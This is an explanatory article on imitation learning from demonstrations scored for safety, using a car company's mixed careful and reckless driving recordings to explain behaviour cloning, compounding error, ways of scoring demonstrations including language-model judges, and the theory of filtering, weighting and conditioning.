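# Imitation learning from demonstrations scored for safety and desirability

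## Imitation learning and the trouble with unsafe demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, a self-driving car or a language model, learns how to act from recorded examples of behaviour, called demonstrations. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for machines that act in the world, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. An agent trained to copy will copy everything in the demonstrations, including behaviour that nobody wants repeated. One remedy is to score the demonstrations for safety or desirability and use the scores to determine what the agent copies, ignores or avoids.

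Learning to act from recordings is an old idea. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau drove a Carnegie Mellon test vehicle while a computer stored coarse camera images and his steering angles. He then trained a small neural network, ALVINN, to predict the angle from the image. Driving systems now have far better sensors and larger networks, but *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) states that the central formulation has not changed. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) describe the same technique as the main basis of large-scale robot control today.

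### Copying a mixed set of drivers

Suppose a company holds recordings of 10,000 car journeys through one city. The driver is careful in 9,000 of them, but in the other 1,000 the driver tailgates, cuts across lanes and accelerates through lights about to turn red. Such mixtures are common. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) point out in *DexDICE* that driving data contain fast, risky manoeuvres alongside conservative ones.

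Each recording is divided into small time steps. Each step has a state $s$ (the car's position and speed, the road, the other vehicles) and an action $a$ (how far the driver turns the wheel or presses a pedal). The sequence of states and actions over a whole journey is called a trajectory. The company wants to use the recordings to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability it gives to action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ is the list of the network's adjustable numbers. The same terms apply to a language model, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or word fragment.

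The simplest way to get a policy is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary prediction. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives its loss function, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, from one question: how probable would the recorded actions be if the policy had been at the wheel? Treating the recorded steps as independent, one multiplies their probabilities together. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns maximising into minimising. Averaged over all $M$ recorded steps, the result is

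$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j).$$

A step adds about 0.11 to the sum if the policy gives the driver's actual choice a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the sum, using a small batch of steps at a time.

This formula has no term for safety, so a step in which a driver runs a light counts as much as one in which a driver stops. Suppose that at a yellow light, nine in ten recorded drivers brake and one in ten accelerates, and let $p$ be the probability that the policy brakes. The average loss is $-0.9\log p - 0.1\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.9$. So the policy that fits the data perfectly runs the light one time in ten. More data of the same kind will not help, since it only makes the estimate of 0.9 more precise.

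A policy that imitates both careful and reckless drivers can spread the same number of violations over many more journeys. Suppose every journey passes twenty lights that require braking, and careful drivers always brake while reckless ones never do. In the recordings, 90% of journeys contain no violation. If a policy acts only on the current state and can't tell from it which kind of driver it is copying, it has a 90% chance of braking at each light, independently of the others. About 88% of its journeys will then include at least one violation, although the average is two per journey in both cases. Real states do reveal something about the driver, through the car's speed for instance, so a real policy would probably fall somewhere in between.

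For continuous actions such as pedal pressure, engineers often minimise the squared distance between the predicted action and the recorded one. The best prediction is then the average of what the drivers did. If some drivers braked and others accelerated, that average may be to coast into the junction, which no driver in the data chose.

### Small errors and unfamiliar states

A perfect copy of a mixed group of demonstrators is therefore unsafe, and real copies are imperfect. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, shows how errors compound in a driving game. The policy steers slightly wrong. The car is no longer in the middle of the road, so the next image looks unlike most of the training images, and the next prediction is worse. Soon the car reaches the road's edge, where the human driver almost never was, and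 then leaves the road. The cloned policy failed three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra data of the same kind fixed this. Neither underfitting nor overfitting explained the failures, since a simple linear predictor was adequate for the task and errors on held-out data were close to those on the training data.

This is compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced it to a broken assumption. Ordinary supervised learning takes for granted that test cases come from the same source as training cases, whereas a policy's own actions determine which states it meets next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the resulting bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the policy's error rate in the states that the demonstrator visits, let a task last $T$ steps,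 and let each step carry a penalty between 0 and 1. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the total penalty and $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy. One factor of $T$ is there because a first mistake can happen at any step, and the other because everything after it may go wrong too. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, independent mistakes would add up to 0.1 on average. The bound allows 10, and there are problems on which behaviour cloning really does that badly.

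In their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the partly trained policy drives, the demonstrator gives the right action for each state it reached, and the policy is retrained with these answers added to the data. In the driving game, this brought failures close to zero with the same number of examples. The guarantee improves to $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most harm one wrong action can do if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. This value is small for a drift within the lane but large for a failure to brake for a pedestrian.

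Researchers still dispute how badly errors must compound. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss given above need not get worse as tasks get longer, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the family of candidate policies is limited in complexity and contains the demonstrator's own. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and demonstrator did not widen with the length of the task. But the quadratic growth can return when the demonstrator acts at random, unless mistakes are recoverable, and to a learner, a pool of careful and reckless drivers looks much like one driver acting at random. The result is also not a safety guarantee, because it measures the imitator against the demonstrators and does not assume that they are any good. A policy proven to stay close to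 the 10,000 drivers would be about as reckless as they are.

The theoretical results are worse for continuous actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that is stable by itself. It also finds that demonstrations with good coverage of the possible states avoid the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) assumes that changes to the learning procedure cannot remove this growth, and instead studies richer data and policies that commit to several actions at a time.

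Compounding error also doesn't explain every failure of cloning, so the theory is an incomplete guide to what can go wrong on the road. Park and Levine built simulated manipulation tasks with an effectively unlimited supply of scripted, human-like demonstrations. Policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely on the two tasks where they tested this, while policies that committed to 25 actions at once did well. This difference is hard to attribute only to making fewer decisions, and so having fewer chances to err, because they cite a result in which a policy that still decides at every step, but from an older observation, does as well as one that commits in advance.

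Compounding error is one case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those met in use. In compounding error the policy itself causes the shift, but outside conditions such as snow, roadworks or a different city can also cause it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has copied an expert's turns across a city and then comes to an intersection the expert never visited.

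The two problems also make each other worse. Careful drivers are almost never two metres behind a lorry at motorway speed, so nearly all the recorded actions in that state come from reckless drivers. If a small error carries the cloned policy there, it will copy those actions.

### Reward, cost and where a policy spends its time

The literature defines a safe policy using two separate quantities, reward and cost. The reward $r(s,a)$ measures how well a step serves the task, for instance by making progress towards the destination. The cost $c(s,a)$ counts safety violations, for example 1 for each step spent tailgating and 0 otherwise. Reckless journeys often have a high reward as well as a high cost, so a company might not want to discard them all. If reward and cost were merged into one number, saving enough time would offset running a red light.

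A policy's total reward and cost depend on where it goes as well as on what it does there. The visitation distribution captures both. As Seo and colleagues define it,

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a),$$

where $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the whole sum to 1. If the entries for tailgating add up to 0.02, the policy spends 2% of its weighted time tailgating. Not every distribution is attainable, because a car must get into a state before it can spend time there: the weight on each state has to equal the share of journeys that begin in it plus the discounted flow from the states before it.

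With this notation, a constrained decision problem takes one line:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le \delta.$$

The objective is to do the task as well as possible while keeping the average cost within a limit $\delta$. Setting $\delta = 0$ forbids all violations.

Many newer imitation methods look for a policy whose visitation distribution $d_\pi$ is as close as possible to that of the demonstrations. This penalizes the policy for drifting into unusual states as well as for choosing unusual actions, which partly addresses compounding error. It does not address the problem of the reckless drivers, because their visits are part of the distribution the policy is trained to match.

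Imitation learning is needed mainly because people usually cannot write down $r$ and $c$. Seo and colleagues describe safety requirements as nuanced, dependent on context and hard to measure with instruments. For example, a following distance that is safe on a dry road is dangerous on ice. A badly written reward is also dangerous, because an agent may maximise it in ways its designers did not intend.

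Another option is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behavior to the reward and cost it observes. A car trained this way would have to run red lights to learn that doing so is dangerous. DAgger has a milder form of the same problem because a half-trained policy must drive, although the demonstrator can do part of the driving in the early rounds. A good simulator allows the agent to explore harmlessly and at little expense. Where no such simulator exists and mistakes injure people, the remaining option is offline learning, in which the learner receives a fixed set of recordings and never acts during training. The drawback is that nobody corrects the policy in the states it drifts into, and its errors first appear in use.

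### Scores, and three questions about them

Offline learners can also use demonstrations that people have flagged as bad. A person who could not write a cost function for every moment of driving can often say that a particular journey went badly. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran base *SafeMIL* (2025) and their later *OSIL* (2026) on the observation that precise costs for each step are hard to specify, but it is often feasible to collect whole trajectories of risky behaviour. They call these trajectories "non-preferred", while other papers use "undesirable" or "bad". "Flagged demonstrations" is a plainer name for all of them. The rest of the data is frequently a much larger set of unlabelled demonstrations, with good and bad mixed together.

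The more general notion is the desirability score, a term from *Select to Perfect* (Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues, 2024). They assign a number to the joint record of a group, such as the count of incidents among all the cars in a recording, because a group's outcome is often easier to observe than any one member's part in it. It is easier, for example, to find out the final score of a football match than to agree on how much each player contributed. The idea extends readily to a single journey, step or driver. Franzmeyer and colleagues add that such a score may cover only part of what people want, such as the aspects related to safety, and leave the rest of the behaviour to ordinary imitation.

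A score can enter training in four ways. Filtering drops every demonstration whose score misses a threshold and applies behavioural cloning to the rest. Weighting keeps all the demonstrations and uses the score to set how much each one counts in the loss. Conditioning gives the policy the score as an extra input during training, then sets that input to a high value when the policy is used. An avoidance term in the training objective pushes the policy away from flagged demonstrations. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) takes this last approach, moving the policy's visitation distribution towards that of good data and away from that of bad data.

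Whether the learned policy drives safely depends on three questions, and the evidence supports a different answer to each. The first is whether the score is right. An incident count can rate a reckless driver who was lucky above a careful driver who was hit from behind, and a policy that follows that score faithfully will learn to imitate the reckless driver and avoid driving like the careful one.

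Another question is whether the agent follows the score in familiar situations. Even if every score is correct, filtering by score might leave too few journeys to learn from, or a policy conditioned on the score might learn to ignore it. Testing the agent on the streets of the city where the journeys were recorded can answer this question.

Scoring the demonstrations cannot show whether a driving policy will be safe in new situations such as snow, because the scores cover only recorded behaviour and the company's recordings contain no snow. A policy that brakes at every yellow light in the recorded city may have learned to brake for yellow lights or to brake at those particular junctions, and its behaviour on the recorded streets would be the same either way.

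## How demonstrations are scored and how reliable the scores are

The car company already has one set of scores, its list of journeys that ended in a crash, a fine or a complaint, but most reckless journeys end in none of these. To score the rest, the company could pay people to watch the recordings, train a classifier on a few labelled journeys, or have a language model rate each one. These options differ greatly in price. They also differ in whether they tend to score journeys too high or too low, which can matter more for a training set than the overall error rate.

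### Steps, trajectories, drivers and groups

Scoring every step gives the most information and takes the most work. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) assembled 9,203 scored steps from language-model agents, which carry out tasks by sending commands to software. Two language models independently labelled each step "execute", "ask" (check with the user first) or "refuse", following a list of fourteen patterns. The researchers settled the disagreements and checked the whole test set by hand.

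A step alone may not determine the right label. A routine database change is fine if the user has approved such changes in advance, but the agent should ask first if the user wants to confirm anything irreversible. When Chen and colleagues added user profiles that changed the correct answer, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.5%.

Giving each trajectory a single score takes much less work than scoring every step, but it is less precise. If a driver tailgates for two minutes of an hour-long journey, a low score also counts against the other 58 minutes. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, give every step its trajectory's score and argue that this does little harm because the important steps recur in other high-scoring trajectories. Methods that recover step-by-step costs from trajectory labels are a separate line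 of work.

Scoring each demonstrator takes even less work, because one judgement covers all of a driver's recordings. However, Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, argue that novices improve with practice, so a fixed rating will be wrong for some of their demonstrations. A group score doesn't show which member caused the outcome.

### Incident records, human raters and written rules

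Incident records cost almost nothing, but they measure harm rather than behaviour, so luck distorts them. *HazardAuditor* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by labelling what an agent attempts. A trajectory is unsafe if the agent tries to send a password to an outsider, even if the command fails, and safe if the agent reads a malicious instruction but refuses to follow it. By the same rule, the car company would mark down a driver who ran a red light across an empty junction, but somebody would have to watch the recording to do so.

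Human annotators sometimes disagree when they score the same recording. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two annotators labeled each of 160 agent trajectories safe or unsafe and agreed on 128 (80%). Agreement on whether a task succeeded tends to be higher. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 89% of 100 trajectories. Some of that agreement could be chance, since 44% of the runs passed and two people guessing "pass" at that rate would agree about 51% of the time. Correcting for chance gives a score of $(0.89-0.51)/(1-0.51)$, or about 0.78, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

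Labeling trajectories by hand is slow. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) had nine graduate students label 931 trajectories of agents using phone apps. Two to four students labeled each trajectory, and pairs of students still disagreed 12% of the time about whether the agent had succeeded.

Precise instructions probably make scores more reliable. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators judged 216 trajectories against safety criteria written for each case and agreed on 210. Both had worked on agent safety, which may partly explain the agreement, and writing such criteria takes work.

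A program can apply a rule without any disagreement, if people can state the rule formally. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, do this for simulated household robots. One of their rules is

$$G(\text{OvenOn} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{Nearby}(\text{Oven}, \text{KitchenPaper})),$$

where $G$ means "at all times", the arrow means "implies" and $\neg$ means "not". Checking 500 such rules takes about one second. The checker needs to know the state of every relevant object, though, which a simulator records and a video does not. It also finds only the hazards that someone thought to write down.

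### From rankings to rewards

A rater who can't put a number on a journey may still be able to say which of two journeys was safer. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, describe how such comparisons become a reward function. A neural network assigns a number $\hat r_\theta(s)$ to each state. Adding these up over a trajectory $\tau_i$ gives a total $R_i$. If raters preferred trajectory $j$ to trajectory $i$, the loss for that pair is

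$$-\log \frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}.$$

If the preferred trajectory totals 5 and the other totals 3, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the totals are swapped, the loss is 2.13. Training changes $\theta$ to reduce the average loss over all the pairs, which lowers the scores of states that occur mainly in worse-ranked trajectories. The network thus learns to score every state from people's rankings of whole trajectories.

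In theory, a few comparisons can eliminate most of the reward functions that might be correct, because each one rules some out. If each comparison cut the set of candidates at random, it would halve the set on average, and seven would remove more than 99%. Brown and colleagues note that random cuts are not possible in practice, so this figure is an ideal.

D-REX avoids human ranking, which its developers call tedious and prone to error. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to that policy's actions, and assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. It then ranks the behaviour by noise level, learns a reward function from the ranking, and uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy on that reward. On simulated robots and Atari games, the resulting policies could significantly outperform the demonstrator.

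D-REX is good at inferring what a clumsy demonstrator was trying to do but poor at detecting recklessness. A clone of the company's mixed drivers runs one yellow light in ten even without added noise, and D-REX would rank that clone above every noisier version.

### Learning from a few labelled demonstrations

Suppose experts certify 50 journeys as careful and leave the other 9,950 unlabelled, although nearly 90% of those are careful too. A classifier trained to treat the 50 as good and the rest as bad learns to recognise those 50 journeys rather than careful driving in general. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) finds the same mistake in methods that train a classifier to tell demonstrations from the imitator's own attempts. As the imitator improves, more of its attempts deserve to count as good, but the classifier is still trained to label them bad.

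Positive-unlabelled learning corrects the mistake with some arithmetic. Let $d(s,a)$ be the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step is good, and let $\eta$ be the share of good steps in the unlabelled data. Any average over the unlabelled data is $\eta$ times the average over good steps plus $1-\eta$ times the average over bad ones. Rearranging gives the loss on the bad steps, although nobody has identified a single one of them:

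$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[-\log(1-d)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}[-\log(1-d)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[-\log(1-d)].$$

Adding $\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[-\log d]$, the loss on good steps, gives the objective that *Discriminator-Guided Model-Based Offline Imitation Learning* (2022) uses to tell expert steps from poor ones. With finite data, the right-hand side can fall below zero, although a true average loss cannot, and a flexible network will overfit as a result. A common fix is to replace negative estimates with zero.

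The method has two weak points. Somebody must guess $\eta$, which is what the company wants to know, and the certified journeys must be typical of all good ones. If the experts only watched daytime recordings, the classifier may reject careful driving at night.

*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) adds a second stage. A preliminary classifier picks out the unlabelled states that are most clearly bad, and the final classifier learns from these and the good examples. The method's results depended little on the guess for $\eta$.

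*Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Wang, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) creates its own bad examples. The method starts with a labelled set only 0.1–0.4% as large as the mixed data and makes mismatched pairs by combining states with actions taken from other moments or drawn at random. A classifier learns to distinguish these from real pairs, then scores every step of every unlabelled trajectory. The average over a trajectory is its confidence score. The acceptance threshold is set at a dip in the distribution of these scores, which should separate good trajectories from bad ones. Several classifiers vote, the accepted trajectories replace the labelled set, and the cycle repeats until the set stops changing. Ordinary behaviour cloning on the accepted trajectories beat several competing methods, including on a real robot hand that pushed and lifted a cube.

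Such a classifier measures resemblance to the labelled examples. Wang and colleagues include a test with two equally capable experts, in which the classifier should accept one and reject the other. Accepting only one suits behaviour cloning, which works best with one consistent demonstrator. But resemblance is an indirect measure of safety, because a careful driver with an unusual style may be rejected, and none of the manufactured examples shows a reckless driver whose actions are consistent with one another.

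### Finding faulty demonstrations without labels

Sojib and Begum use no labels. They collected 1,200 demonstrations from 15 people with no robotics experience, who steered simulated and real robot arms with a phone. Their detector, BED, assumes that correct demonstrations outnumber faulty ones and resemble each other, while each faulty one goes wrong in its own way.

BED trains a cloned policy together with a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each of $N$ demonstrations. In its simplest form, it minimises

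$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i E_i + k\Big(mN - \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\Big)^2,$$

where $E_i$ is the policy's average squared error on demonstration $i$, $m$ is the share of demonstrations that the user believes to be correct, and $k$ sets the strength of the second term. Lowering the weights of hard-to-predict demonstrations reduces the first term. The second term prevents the trivial solution of setting every weight to zero. A further term penalises unusual paths, and at the end BED rounds the weights and drops the demonstrations that got 0.

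On the real robot, a policy trained only on expert demonstrations always moved a spoon from its holder to a cup. Replacing 20% of the demonstrations with novices' failed attempts cut the success rate to 20%, and filtering with BED restored it to 100%. In another test, the replacements came from novices who displaced the holder but still got the spoon into the cup. The success rate fell to zero, although filtering by task success would have kept all of those demonstrations.

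Across five tasks, BED missed 15 of 104 failed attempts by novices and 27 of 104 demonstrations that someone had spoiled on purpose, for example by picking up a spoon efficiently and then throwing it on the table. Sojib and Begum explain that the spoiled demonstrations have a lot in common with correct ones. Reckless driving is more like these than like a novice's failed attempts, since a habitual tailgater drives fluently and predictably. On a road where most people speed, BED's assumptions would lead it to flag the driver who keeps to the limit.

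A demonstration can also be flawless but wrong for a particular learner. For example, a loaded lorry that copied a sports car's late braking into a bend would go through the barrier. Cao and Sadigh therefore multiply a feasibility score by an optimality score. To measure feasibility, they train a network on random runs of the learner in a simulator to predict which action leads from one state to the next. The simulated learner then tries to follow the demonstration. The feasibility score is 1 if it stays close, 0 if it ends up far away, and in between otherwise.

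The optimality score compares the demonstration's total reward $G$ with $G_{\text{best}}$, the highest total among feasible demonstrations that started nearby:

$$w_o = \exp\left(-\frac{(G-G_{\text{best}})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how fast the score falls. Comparing neighbours keeps the score from favouring journeys that simply began near their destination. The product of the two scores decides how often training draws on each demonstration's steps. On a robot arm restricted to three joints, with half the demonstrations coming from a seven-joint arm, the product led to a better policy than either score alone.

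The method needs a simulator and a total reward for every demonstration, which the company may not have. In the simulated driving test, the reward combined reaching the goal and hitting an obstacle into one number, so the optimality score can't separate unsafe driving from slow driving.

### Language models as judges

A language model can score a trajectory quickly and cheaply, so researchers increasingly use one in place of a human rater. For robots, they use models that accept video as well as text. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on whether they could tell if a robot had succeeded in each of 2,197 recorded attempts at manipulation tasks. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where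 the answer depends on whether two parts touched. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to report success, and longer reasoning did not fix this.

Some of the mistakes are glaring. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave five points out of five to a robot that had collapsed beside the closed drawer it was supposed to open. A stricter threshold partly fixes this. In *VLAW* (2026), a yes-or-no judge model passed too many failed runs, and accepting a run only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 reduced that number.

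The *SENTINEL* study found the same leniency in safety judgments. Zhan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 control a simulated household robot and judge the robot's trajectories so that it could try again. The judge passed 95% of the safe trajectories but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones. In one case, it failed to flag a metal spoon in a microwave in all three rounds. Feedback from the formal rules raised the share of safe trajectories by 10.8 percentage points, while feedback from the judge raised it by 5.2 points.

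If a judge with these error rates filtered 1,000 trajectories, 100 of them unsafe, it would keep 855 of the 900 safe ones and at most 83 of the 100 unsafe ones. The 83 may be too high because Zhan and colleagues also count it as a miss when the judge flags the wrong part of an unsafe trajectory, which a filter would discard anyway. Even if all 83 were kept, the unsafe share would fall only from 10% to 8.8%, so a policy cloned from the filtered data would learn from almost the same mixture. Zhan and colleagues call the judge's signal essentially uncorrelated with real hazards. That slightly overstates the problem, since the judge flagged at least 17% of unsafe trajectories and only 5% of safe ones, but it is close enough to the truth for anyone planning to use the judge as a filter.

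Other judges err the opposite way. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, tested models on 1,000 tool-use trajectories, about half of them unsafe, and had five people check every label. GPT-5.4 caught 87.1% of the unsafe trajectories, but only 68.5% of those it flagged were unsafe, which means that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge of single replies from agents with a long-term memory missed just 2 of 177 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe ones. Applying each judge's error rates to the same 1,000 trajectories gives:

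| Judge | Safe kept (of 900) | Unsafe kept (of 100) | Unsafe share of kept data | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Zhan and colleagues | 855 | 83 | 8.8% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Li and colleagues | 735 | 29 | 3.8% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4, Li and colleagues | 544 | 13 | 2.3% | 63% |
| Judge in *Remembering More, Risking More* | 751 | 1 | 0.1% | 85% |

These judges were tested on different material, so the table doesn't rank the models. It does show that the share of correct verdicts is a poor guide to how well a judge filters. The judge with the most correct verdicts leaves more unsafe data in the filtered set than any other, and a judge that passed everything would be right 90% of the time. *DailySafe* (2026) more recently reports that Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual safety verdicts on 269 of 300 trajectories (89.7%), but this figure has the same limitation because it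 pools safe and unsafe trajectories.

The reliability of a model's scores may depend as much on the material as on the model. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7, which missed most of the hazards in simulated homes, recognised 82% of the steps that an office agent should refuse, while GPT-5.5 recognised 52%. A dangerous command appears in the text, but a judge has to work out from distances that a candle is too close to a towel. Clear criteria may help model judges as they help people. With the case-by-case criteria of *LPS-Bench*, DeepSeek-R1 matched the annotators on 202 of the 210 trajectories on which the annotators agreed with each other. Without such criteria, some apparent errors reflect real ambiguity. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, GPT-5.4 agreed with individual annotators 78% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other.

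A strict judge looks like the better choice for filtering, because unlabelled data are often plentiful and losing a third of them may be acceptable. But a strict judge probably doesn't discard safe trajectories at random. The safe ones in *ATBench* include cases in which an agent handles a threat correctly, and a judge that reacts to the threat will flag those first. The company's filter would then remove the already rare journeys in which a careful driver got out of a dangerous situation.

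## Theory: what filtering, weighting and conditioning do to an imitator

Once the company has scored its journeys, it must choose how to use the scores in training. Given enough data, filtering, weighting and conditioning lead to closely related policies, and a short probability calculation shows how far each one moves the policy from the recorded mixture. An avoidance term needs separate mathematics, such as the error bound for the SafeDICE method or the convexity result for ContraDICE.

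### The policy each method aims at

Let $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ be the share of recorded drivers who take action $a$ in state $s$, and call a journey good if its score passes the threshold. Since behaviour cloning reproduces the proportions in its data, a policy cloned from the good journeys alone takes each action as often as they do. By Bayes' rule,

$$\pi_{\text{filter}}(a \mid s) = p(a \mid s, \text{good}) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{p(\text{good} \mid s, a)}{p(\text{good} \mid s)}.$$

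The factor $p(\text{good} \mid s, a)$ is the share of journeys that turn out good after action $a$ in state $s$. The denominator doesn't depend on the action and only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Conditioning fits both $p(a \mid s, \text{good})$ and $p(a \mid s, \text{bad})$. Asking for "good" selects the first, which is the same policy that filtering gives. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive the same formula for policies that take the user's desired total reward, or return, as input. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that predicts actions from a desired return. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) calls both filtering and conditioning "success conditioning".

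Weighting multiplies each step's loss by a number $w(s,a)$ that the engineer chooses. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_0(a \mid s)\,w(s,a)$, with $w(s,a)$ replacing the factor $p(\text{good} \mid s,a)$ that filtering produces. Filtering is the special case in which every step of a good journey has weight 1 and every other step has weight 0. The average weight for action $a$ in state $s$ is then $p(\text{good} \mid s,a)$.

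At the yellow light, 90% of drivers brake. Suppose 95% of journeys turn out well after braking there and 50% after accelerating. Filtering or conditioning raises the probability of braking to $0.855/(0.855+0.05)$, or 94.5%, so the policy accelerates 5.5% of the time instead of 10%. Weights of 1 for braking and 0.01 for accelerating would reduce that to 0.1%. A common choice is $w = e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ estimates how well things go after the action and $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights differ. Large weights change the policy just as much when the estimate is wrong.

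A negative weight rewards the policy for making an action less probable. Because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, training can increase this reward indefinitely by pushing the probability toward zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the result for language models as catastrophic failure. Leaving out the negative examples keeps the objective bounded and the training stable, but the policy loses whatever it could have learned from them.

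All these formulas assume unlimited data, a network flexible enough to fit them, and training that finds the optimum. They also require some good journeys through every state, since otherwise the denominator is zero. Russo also assumes that the demonstrator is a single policy acting on the current state. Recordings pooled from different drivers meet this condition only if the state includes the journey so far, from which a network can infer what kind of driver it is copying.

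### Why deleting the crashes hardly helps

We can apply the formula to the crash record, the score the company can get most easily. Suppose that 2,000 of its 10,000 journeys are reckless, twice as many as before, and that 2% of reckless journeys and 0.1% of careful ones end in a crash. The recordings then contain about 48 crashes, 40 of them on reckless journeys. Deleting all 48 leaves 1,960 reckless journeys out of 9,952, which lowers their share from 20% to 19.7%.

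The filter in this example fails even though every crash label is accurate. Reckless driving usually ends well, so keeping only the drives with good outcomes barely lowers the odds of recklessness. The filter multiplies those odds by the ratio of the chance of a good outcome under reckless driving to the chance under careful driving, $0.98/0.999 \approx 0.98$.

A score that estimates risk filters much better. Suppose a reviewer who watches for tailgating and late braking flags 80% of the reckless journeys and 5% of the careful ones. Filtering leaves 400 reckless journeys and 7,600 careful ones, so the reckless share falls to 5%. The reviewer makes 800 errors, while the crash record has none, so accuracy is again a poor guide to how well a score filters.

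Averaging over many journeys by the same driver also works, because luck evens out while habits persist. If each driver is consistently careful or consistently reckless, and the company drops every driver who has crashed at least once, the expected results are:

| Journeys recorded per driver | Careful drivers dropped | Reckless share of remaining journeys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 19.7% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 17.1% |
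| 100 | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 0.5% |

Ten journeys per driver are far too few. Rarer harms require longer records, and the assumption that drivers never change is harder to defend over a longer record.

Russo gives a general measure of how much a filter can achieve, which he calls action-influence. He considers the chance of a good outcome after each action, divides its standard deviation across the demonstrators' actions by its mean, and squares this ratio. The result equals the relative improvement from switching to the filtered policy for one step. If we treat driving style as a single choice made at the start of a journey, the ratio is $0.0076/0.9952$ and its square is about 0.00006, so the crash rate falls from 0.480% to 0.474%.

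The same square also measures how far the filtered policy has moved from the original. The company can therefore test the filter without any new driving, by comparing the two policies on the recorded journeys. If they hardly differ, the filter has had almost no effect.

To repeat the procedure, the company would have to let the new policy drive, record the new crashes, filter and retrain, because filtering the same recordings again would remove nothing. Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that such repetition converges to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. For a single decision, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required, but that logarithm is multiplied by a factor that becomes very large when the best two actions have similar success rates. In the crash example,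 bringing the reckless share down to 1% would take about 170 rounds, and the policy on the road would be partly reckless in every round.

### Conditioning on luck

Conditioning on a good outcome has the same problem, and a high target can make it worse. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a gambling task. One action always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. In the recordings, an agent picks at random among these and a third option. A policy conditioned on a payoff of 1 copies every run that ended with that payoff, including the lucky gambles, so it takes the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data can't help, because the policy has learned the recorded proportions correctly.

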